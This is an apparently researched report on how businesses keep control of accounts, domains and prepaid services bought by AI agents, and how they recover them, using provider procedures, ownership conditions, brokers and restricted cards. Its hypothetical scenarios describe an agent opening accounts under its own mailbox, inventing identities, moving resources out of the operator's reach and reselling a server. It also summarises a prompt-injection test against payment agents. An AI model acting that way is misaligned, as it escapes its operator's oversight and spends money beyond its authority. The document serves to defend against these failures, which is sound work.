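Google uses this method for administrators who have lost access to Google Workspace, its office software for companies, or Cloud Identity, its login service. It first offers to send a code to a recovery email address or phone. If the administrator never set one up, Google asks for a DNS record, which usually takes a few minutes to become visible. Once Google finds the record, the administrator can choose a new password immediately. If Google can't find it within 48 hours, the attempt fails. The administrator can then contact Google's support staff, who may ask for more evidence. Customers who bought their domain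 while signing up for Workspace use a separate form, and a support agent handles their requests.

If the agent is the only administrator, any active user on the domain can also ask Google to make them a super administrator. The user must prove control of the domain with a DNS record. Google then contacts the existing administrators and promotes the user if those administrators are inactive and don't respond. An agent that still answers its email could presumably prevent the promotion, so the operator should stop the agent before making the request.

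None of this helps with a Google Cloud project that the agent opened with a personal Gmail address, because the company doesn't own gmail.com and so can't prove ownership of the domain.

Microsoft has a procedure for accounts that people opened without telling their company. If someone signs up for certain Microsoft services with a work address, Microsoft adds that person to a directory for the email domain. The directory is "unmanaged", meaning it has no administrator. An agent with a company address could create such a directory by starting a free trial.

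The company can take over the directory in two ways. In an internal takeover, someone signs up for Microsoft's Power BI with an address on the domain, accepts the offer to become administrator and adds a DNS record. That person then runs the directory as it is. In an external takeover, the company adds the domain to a directory it already manages, and the users, subscriptions and licenses move there.

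External takeovers work for only a few services, such as Exchange Online and the free version of Power Apps, and not for plans that include SharePoint or OneDrive. Microsoft has a command that forces the takeover when other services block it, but the command deletes the old directory ten days later. A company should check what the agent stored there before running the command.

Neither procedure is meant for a directory that already has an administrator, even one who has disappeared. In *Domain Takeover*, Mogotu (2026), an IT consultant, asked for help with a domain stuck in a directory whose administrator account no longer existed. Mogotu had already added the DNS record, but Microsoft's representative still had to pass the case to the company's Data Protection team through a support ticket.

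### Domain capture

Domain capture at software companies also relies on DNS records, but how much control a business gets varies widely.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, gives a company the most control over accounts under its email domain. Users own their accounts by default, but claiming the domain "transfers the ownership to you", according to Atlassian's *Verify domains and claim managed accounts*. Notion's *Domain management* describes how to list and delete workspaces, which are shared collections of documents. Anthropic lets a business claim individual Claude accounts. In Slack, claiming a domain mainly restricts what people can join, according to *Claim and verify email domains*.

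| Company | What the operator can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Edit or deactivate accounts, and become administrator of apps they opened | The accounts on the operator's domain are no longer administrators of the app, or another Atlassian customer has already claimed them |
| Notion | Delete a workspace once the domain has been verified for 14 days | The workspace has more than one member or an unpaid bill |
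| Anthropic | Close personal accounts after at least 30 days | The account is on a Team plan |
| Slack | Stop members from using company addresses to join outside workspaces | The operator wants to take over a workspace that already exists |

Atlassian also emails administrators about apps that users on their domain have opened on their own. Atlassian's *Review discovered apps* describes a "Join as admin" button, which gives the operator administrative rights and access to billing details. The list of discovered apps includes those opened before the company verified its domain, but leaves out apps from users who had already changed to an outside email address.

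An operator should verify its domain with Atlassian before giving an agent an email address on it. After that, Atlassian no longer lets users change their email addresses or delete their accounts, so the agent can't move its account to another mailbox.

Claiming a domain in Slack could make it harder to find a workspace that an agent opened, even though the workspace may still be running. According to Slack's *Claim domains on Enterprise Grid*, once a company claims its domain, members who log in no longer see outside workspaces that used the domain for sign-ups.

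Some of these tools require an expensive plan. Atlassian's list of apps needs its Guard Standard service, and Notion lets only Enterprise customers delete other people's workspaces. For a small company with one missing account, the upgrade might cost more than the subscription it wants to recover.

### The $600 subscription under the company's domain

In the invented example, the agent bought an annual software subscription for $600. Suppose it registered with an email address at the operator's domain, and the operator finds the charge 30 days later.

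The operator opens the mailbox, or has its IT staff restore it, and requests a password reset. The operator then changes the recovery details, logs out all other sessions, and removes any keys and users the agent added. It can use all of the roughly $551 left on the subscription.

If the agent also set up an MFA app that nobody can find, the operator has to ask the vendor for help or use domain capture. A 14-day wait would use up about $23 of the subscription, and a 30-day wait about $49. The type of domain capture matters more than the wait. The operator could keep using the software with a feature like Atlassian's, but one like Notion's would only let it delete the agent's workspace, losing the work in it and probably the remaining months of the subscription.

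Owning the domain doesn't always give the operator control of the payments. For example, Anthropic can't cancel a Claude subscription bought through Apple's App Store, so the buyer has to cancel it with their Apple login.

### The same subscription under an outside mailbox

Suppose the agent opened the account using an outside email address whose inbox the operator can't access. The operator's only evidence of the account is a $600 charge on its card.

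The operator can send the vendor the date and amount of the charge and the last four digits of the card, which should be enough to find the account. The vendor could then refund the money, close the account or give the operator the login. Proof of payment supports a refund fairly well, closure less well and a handover poorly.

A refund is the safest option for the vendor because the money normally goes back to the card that paid, so someone who falsely claims to be the cardholder gains nothing. The vendor's terms may still rule out a refund, as Adobe's do for subscribers who cancel after 14 days.

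Closing the account could harm an innocent customer, but the vendor can suspend it first and restore it if the holder complains. A vendor might also agree to close an account because it expects a bank dispute over the payment.

A handover is much riskier, because the new owner can read everything in the account, lock out the previous owner and delete their work, and the vendor can't undo that afterwards. Payers often don't own the accounts they pay for. Parents pay for their children's subscriptions, and clients pay for their contractors' software. In the previous section's example, the furniture shop reimbursed Maya for a server she had rented in her own name. Card details also leak, so if vendors handed over accounts to anyone who could describe a payment, a thief with a stolen card statement could take every account on it.

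The operator might get the $600 back faster by disputing the charge with its bank. But the vendor would probably then close the account, and the operator could lose any data the agent had stored there. As with a domain name, a dispute would also weaken the operator's claim to the account. An operator that needs the data should ask the vendor to preserve it before disputing the charge.

Purchases through AWS Marketplace's express checkout raise the same problem if the operator can't get into the email or social login the agent used.

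### Company documents and court orders

Some providers will consider documents if the automatic checks fail. SK C&C's *[Account] Changed phone but do not remember Root account MFA*, a help page from a cloud services company, describes AWS's process. The customer contacts AWS Support and goes through a phone check, then fills in an AWS form and has it notarized, meaning that an official confirms who signed it. AWS reviews the form before restoring access.

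A notarized form or a company registration can prove who the operator is, but it connects the operator to the account only if the account's records contain matching details, such as the operator's real name and address. If the agent invented a company when it signed up, the documents won't match. Operators can improve their chances of recovering an account by giving the agent a fixed set of true company details and telling it to use them on every form.

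A court order is the strongest evidence, because a provider under the court's jurisdiction has to obey it whatever name is on the account, but it is also the slowest and most expensive to get. In the United States, a company can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the provider reveal who holds an account. The provider may only have the agent's email address, which the operator already knew. Hiring a lawyer is rarely worthwhile to recover a $600 subscription, but it could be for a server that holds customer records or is attacking other computers.

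### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

The most useful preparation is to require the agent to use the same recovery address, controlled by the operator, for every account. Every welcome email then arrives at that address, so the operator can find the accounts as well as recover them.

The operator should also keep an entry for each account, with:

- the provider, account number and login address;
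- the recovery address, phone number and MFA device;
- the sign-up date, invoice and last four digits of the card;
- the date when the prepaid term ends.

These details help when dealing with support staff. Google, for example, may ask a locked-out administrator questions about the account, though the administrator doesn't have to answer all of them correctly. An operator could set its payment software to block a purchase until the agent has filled in the entry.

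Records of an account an agent opened should be stored outside that account, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them later. AWS gives similar advice about root passwords. A company that keeps its root password in a program running in the same AWS account can't open that program if it loses the password.

Finally, the operator can sign a statement of the agent's authority, much like a delegation token, before the agent signs up for anything. The statement should name the agent, its mailbox, the providers it may use and its spending limit. In the outside-mailbox case, it would connect the operator to the mailbox, whereas the card statement connects the operator only to the payment. A vendor might still refuse a handover, but it would have better evidence than a card charge. The operator should sign early because a vendor has good reason to doubt a statement written after the dispute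 began.

A proposal in Fortune (2026) would make such statements easier to use. Each job would have its own reference number, which the agent would include in its requests and every company involved would keep in its records. The number wouldn't contain a name or account number, and it wouldn't give the agent any authority by itself, so the agent's provider would have to link it to a signed record of what the user had approved. An operator could then give the same number to the hosting company, the registrar and the software vendor, and each could look up its part of the job. This would work only with sellers that agreed to record the number.

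## Which designs keep prepaid purchases under the operator's control

To recover an account, an operator has to rely on old records and the provider's goodwill. It can avoid this by arranging the accounts before the agent spends any money. Six conditions together guarantee revocable operator control. Five apply to each account, and the sixth extends them to every other account the agent can reach.

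### The conditions

- Ownership: the operator is the account owner before the agent spends any money.
- Fixed control: the agent can't change the owner, the recovery channel, the account's members or the organization it belongs to.
- No transfer: the agent can't move what it bought to another account.
- Stopping: the operator can stop each purchase alone, without the agent's help or a decision by the provider's staff.
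- Knowledge: the operator knows that the account and the purchase exist.
- Closure: any other account that the agent can create or pay into also meets the five conditions above.

The name "closure" comes from mathematics. The whole numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another whole number. Similarly, an agent that starts in a safe account and keeps buying things should never end up in an unsafe one.

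"The agent" here includes every program it has started. If the agent has no payment card but a nightly job it wrote can use one, the operator has to count whatever that job can buy as something the agent can buy.

### Why the conditions are enough

Suppose the agent has paid for something in advance and the operator wants to stop it.

1. The purchase is in an account that the operator gave the agent, or in one that the agent created or paid into. Because of closure, the account meets the other five conditions in either case.
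2. Because of ownership, the operator held the highest login when the agent paid.
3. Because of fixed control, the operator still holds it.
4. Because of no transfer, the purchase is still in that account.
5. Because of knowledge, the operator knows where to look.
6. Because of stopping, the operator can switch the purchase off without asking anyone.

An agent might use one account to open a second, and the second to open a third. Closure applies at every step, however long the chain is.

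The argument holds only if the provider's controls work as documented and the operator keeps its own login safe. It does not cover refunds.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organization has "unilateral reach" over a system when it governs every agent in it, but loses that reach when its agents work with other organizations or on the open internet. They discuss how agents interact, but the same is true of accounts. An agent can do business anywhere on the internet, and the conditions keep what it buys within the operator's reach.

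### What goes wrong without each condition

If the operator doesn't own the account, someone else can take away its control. Suppose Maya, the furniture shop's freelance developer, owns the hosting account and has invited the shop's director as a collaborator. The director can stop the server, but Maya can remove the director's access at any time. The operator may also never get control if the agent buys first and is supposed to hand over the account afterwards, because the agent could crash in between.

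Without fixed control, an attacker can remove an account from the company's organization. AWS's *CIRT insights* describes intruders who do this after taking over a member account. The company's policies then no longer apply to the account, and its activity no longer appears in the company's billing alerts or central activity log, so the departure may be among the last things the company sees. These intruders used stolen access, but an agent with the same permission could send the same command.

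A domain name can leave the operator's control even if the account it was bought through does not. According to AWS, a single request starts the transfer of a domain to another AWS account, whose holder has three days to accept. The website keeps working during the transfer, so visitors notice nothing. The receiving account could belong to anyone, so the operator can't rely only on checking that the agent has no second account of its own.

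Owners can usually stop a purchase, but some hosts might only let them turn off renewal, so they would have to ask support staff to shut a server down early. Owners can also lose this control by leaving a bill unpaid, as when AWS suspends an account.

The knowledge condition can fail for more mundane reasons. For example, an agent registers a $12 domain in an account the operator owns, and a filter files the receipt with 300 others in a shared mailbox. The operator could redirect the domain at any time but never does, because it doesn't know the domain exists.

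Closure is the hardest condition to meet. Stripe's catalog includes inboxes from AgentMail, phone numbers from Twilio and domain names from several sellers. An agent can buy all of these under its operator's login, and each purchase can satisfy the other five conditions. But the agent can then use the inbox and phone number to sign up with a host outside the catalog. If it can also pay that host, it can rent a server through an account whose recovery details it can change.

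An operator can't inspect every host, so controlling what the agent can pay with is more practical. A free account can't hold a prepaid server until someone pays for one, so an operator that controls all of the agent's money can tolerate a few stray free accounts. This works only if the agent can't earn money, spend promotional credit on something lasting, or pay a person to rent a server for it.

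### Seven designs compared

| Design | Ownership | Fixed control | No transfer | Stopping | Knowledge | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member account with no root credentials | Yes | If a policy forbids leaving | If a policy forbids transfers | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Orchestrator account on the operator's email | Yes | If the agent has only a token | Depends on the provider | Usually | Yes | Not outside the catalog |
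| AWS project on an employee's personal login | No | If the agent can't use that login | Unclear | No | Often not | No |
| Claimable account, before anyone claims it | No | No | No | It expires | Often not | No |
| Account on the agent's mailbox | No | No | No | No | Perhaps, from a card statement | No |
| Wallet-paid server | No | No | No | Only if the seller obeys the wallet's owner | Perhaps, from the public ledger | No |
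| Account held by a reseller | No | Usually | Usually | No | Usually | No |

The member account comes closest to keeping prepaid purchases under the operator's control. Nobody can sign in as its root user, and AWS says the current owner needs the root email address and password to transfer an account through the ordinary procedure. The remaining risk is that an administrator allows password recovery for some task. AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts* recommends deleting the root credentials again once the task is complete.

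AWS organizations created in the web console after July 10, 2026 start with a default policy that prevents member accounts from leaving or closing themselves, according to AWS. Older organizations and those created from the command line don't get this policy. Coding agents mostly work from the command line, so an organization that an agent sets up probably lacks it. The policy also doesn't cover domain transfers, which the operator has to forbid separately.

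An account opened through Stripe on the operator's email is nearly as good and much less work for a small business. Mestci (2026), in *Stripe*, reports that Stripe's product lead described the service in a talk as a layer "that allows you to own your provider accounts". Providers can also report changes made on their own websites to Stripe, which helps keep the operator's list of purchases current.

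The account's owner is also responsible for its bills. Under Stripe's developer terms for Projects (2026), the user is the provider's customer and is responsible for everything the agent buys, including purchases that exceed its authority or result from hallucinations. The user is also "solely responsible for terminating your Agent's authority".

A reseller buys the service itself and holds the account. The agent may have little chance of taking over such an account, but the operator has to ask the reseller to shut anything down. A contract that required the reseller to act within an hour would help, but it wouldn't give the operator revocable control, since the reseller could be slow or go bankrupt.

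The employee's personal AWS login has a similar weakness. AWS's policies may keep the agent from moving the project out of its organization, but the employee owns that organization. The same design would be quite good for a freelancer who works alone.

A claimable account fails nearly every condition but is still fairly harmless, because the agent can't buy anything in it. But if the agent claims the account, it should be classed with the accounts registered to the agent's mailbox.

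A careless agent is enough to make the designs in the bottom half of the table expensive. An operator can get most of the available protection against carelessness by requiring agents to use the operator's email address at every sign-up and by keeping a list of accounts. The operator also has to control the money to protect against an agent that is trying to keep a server or one that an attacker has manipulated.

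### Brokered purchasing

In brokered purchasing, the agent sends each purchase request to a broker, a service that the operator runs. The broker checks the request and makes the purchase itself, using an account that the agent doesn't own.

If the agent wants the $1,200 server, the process could work like this:

1. The agent states what it needs, for how long, why, and the most it should cost. It doesn't choose the account or the email address.
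2. The broker checks the request against the operator's rules, such as a list of approved sellers, a budget and a maximum term.
3. If no rule allows the purchase, a person decides.
4. The broker looks up the current price and buys the server in the operator's account.
5. It records the account number, the end of the term and how to shut the server down.
6. It gives the agent a key that can use the server but can't transfer it, change its owner or buy more.

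The broker has to be separate from the agent. If both run on the same computer under the same login, the agent may be able to read the broker's passwords or edit its rules.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, deals with several ways the checks could fail. If an agent with $100 left in its budget sends two $80 requests at once, a simple program might compare each with the $100 and approve both. *AESP* checks a request and reserves its amount in one step, so the later request fails. A rule can also require a person to review the first payment made under it. An agent with several rules may do anything that at least one of them permits, so one loose rule can undo all the strict ones. The protocol therefore requires a person to authorize any change that gives an agent more freedom.

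The nearest working version may be the preview system that Stripe offers to platforms, where the platform's own software places the orders. Stripe tells platforms to record the provider, service, price, terms and spending limit for each approval, along with who gave it and when. The software should reload the catalog just before buying. If the price or terms have changed, it has to show the difference and ask for approval again.

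Stripe's guide also warns about mistakes that a homemade broker could easily make. It could trust a provider's product description, which might contain hidden instructions, such as one to order a more expensive plan. It could also resend an order after the connection fails. The preview has no documented way to mark two requests as the same order, so a retry could buy two servers for $2,400. Someone should check whether the original order went through before retrying.

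Large companies already use a form of brokering called account vending, in which an employee requests a cloud account and software creates it with the company's rules in place. AWS calls its version Account Factory. It has also published code that connects account creation to ServiceNow, a system for workplace requests. An agent could request accounts the same way. Account vending settles who owns the account but not what the agent may buy in it, so the operator still needs policies against long commitments.

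Stripe's payment app, Link, handles only the payment. The agent files a spending request and a person approves it. Link then gives the agent a one-time card or payment token, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The agent still fills in the seller's form, so it could enter its own email address as the login. Someone who approves "$1,200, web hosting" may never learn which account holds the server.

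### A published test

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a check that compares each payment with the operator's rules before the money moves. Uchibeke works for APort, the company that developed the check. In 2026 APort offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 AI models, with and without the check, using a simulated bank.

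In the levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, models without the check sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Many runs came from the same contestant's session, so Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty from the 790 sessions rather than the individual runs. Zero failures in 790 sessions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.38% per session.

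The check got this result while denying only 187 of the 25,640 transfers it evaluated, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden.

But a list of approved recipients can block only payments to recipients it excludes. In the level where the rules allowed payment to anyone, it had no one to block. In another level, which had one approved recipient, 809 of 1,293 attack messages got all 14 models to pay that recipient. The rules permitted documented payments to it, and Uchibeke doesn't judge whether these were legitimate. For a broker, this suggests that a list of approved hosts will stop payments to anyone else but may not stop a manipulated agent from ordering five unnecessary servers from an approved host. The operator can at least shut those servers down if it owns the account.

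The test measured who received the money, not who owned the account. There seems to be no comparable published test of ownership, in which agents try to keep a server after their operator decides to take it away.

### Cards that work only at named sellers

An operator that doesn't want to build a broker can give its agent a restricted card. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, Mercury, a financial company that serves startups, lets businesses choose the budget, sellers and spending categories for an agent's card, which declines all other purchases. Only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. Mercury's *Agent cards* adds that an agent may be able to create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's programming interface but can't retrieve their numbers.

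Stripe's cards for agents let the operator's own software approve or decline each payment in real time. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the software receives the seller's name, category and location, the amount, and any notes the operator attached to the card. By default, it has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's standing rules. The operator should therefore keep those rules strict, because otherwise a crash could let through purchases that the software would have declined.

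In Stripe's example, none of these details identifies the customer account at the seller. If the agent spends $1,200 at an approved host, the request looks the same whether the server goes into the operator's account or one the agent opened with its own mailbox. Restricting the agent to approved sellers therefore can't replace the ownership condition.

Restricting an agent to a list of approved sellers reduces the number of places where an unsafe account could hold anything the agent paid for. The operator can open its own account at each approved seller in advance, then look for charges that don't match that account's invoices. It should leave gift card shops and general marketplaces off the list, because the agent could use them to pay sellers that aren't on it. The protection is stronger if a broker holds the card and never gives the agent the number.

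### The $1,812 morning under the best and worst designs

In the invented example, the operator stops the agent three hours after it bought a server, a domain name and a software subscription. The outcome varies greatly with the design.

In the best design, the agent works in a member account with no root credentials and must request every purchase from a broker. The broker buys the $1,200 server commitment in a separate finance account and the domain in another account that the agent can't administer. It takes out the subscription under the operator's recovery address and adds the agent as an ordinary user.

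At noon, the operator tells the broker to refuse new requests. It then enters the member account, shuts down the server and removes every user and key that the agent created. It points the domain to a plain page and deletes the agent's login from the software. This might take 20 minutes if the operator has practiced.

Three hours of a year's prepaid service uses up only about 62 cents of the $1,812. The operator may not get the rest back, but it can still use what it bought. The discount from the commitment can apply to another team's servers, and a person can take over the software subscription.

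Buying the domain in a separate account also lets the operator close the agent's account without losing the domain. AWS says that when a customer closes an account that holds a domain, it sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. An operator that kept everything in one account would have to move the domain out before closing the account.

Under the worst design, the agent has a card and its own mailbox. It registers the domain to an invented person and uses addresses at that domain to open the other two accounts. When the operator cancels the card at noon, the prepaid server can still run for another 8,757 hours, almost a year. The operator finds three charges on the statement but has no login for any of the purchases, and every password reset goes to the agent.

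The operator can ask the host to suspend the server and the software vendor to refund the $600. It may recover more money than under the best design, because a refund is the easiest thing for a cautious seller to give. If the agent had paid for the server from a crypto wallet, the operator would have no card payment to dispute.

### What these designs cost

An agent that needs a domain at 2 a.m. may have to wait until someone wakes up to approve it. When Stripe announced the feature, a person had to review every Link request. A broker can approve routine purchases automatically. This is safer if the operator owns the accounts, because the operator can shut down a bad purchase afterwards and risks only its price. The operator might therefore let the agent have any $12 domain it requests and review only purchases above $50.

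Limits can also block work that the operator wants done. Kernel, which provides web browsers for agents, warns that buying its $200-a-month plan will fail under a Stripe spending limit that is often set at $50, so someone has to raise the limit first. A list of approved sellers has the same drawback when an agent finds a better host that isn't on it. Some legitimate tasks also involve opening accounts, such as testing a company's own sign-up page. An operator could allow these tasks as long as the agent has no way to pay for anything in the accounts it opens.

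The most serious drawback of the best design is that whoever controls the broker and the AWS management account can take over everything the agents use. According to AWS, a single command closes a member account and prints nothing when it succeeds, so an administrator who means to stop an agent could easily close the company's live shop by accident.

Service control policies don't restrict users in the management account, so they can't stop those users from closing accounts. AWS gives an example of a permission rule that companies can attach to administrators to keep them from closing any account labeled "critical". An operator could also require two people to approve a closure. But stopping a server shouldn't be as difficult, since it may be urgent and the operator can start the server again later.

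A company with a dozen agents can probably justify all this, but someone with one agent and a hobby website would probably do better to sign up for the accounts personally and give the agent limited keys.

### What no design can recover

Under any of these designs, the money is gone if the sellers refuse refunds.

The operator also can't take back data that the agent has sent elsewhere. If the agent has copied a customer list to someone else's computer, shutting down the server doesn't delete the copy. The operator can replace stolen passwords and keys so that they stop working, but it can't replace customers' names and addresses. It should save the server's logs before deleting anything, because it may have to tell those customers what happened.

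The agent may also have promised the service to other people. Suppose it divided the $1,200 server among ten small businesses and charged each for a year of web hosting. The operator can switch the server off, but that will take ten websites offline, and their owners may reasonably want refunds. The operator may owe them refunds, depending on how the agent made the sales. The operator might have to keep the server running for a few weeks, with the agent locked out, while the businesses move.
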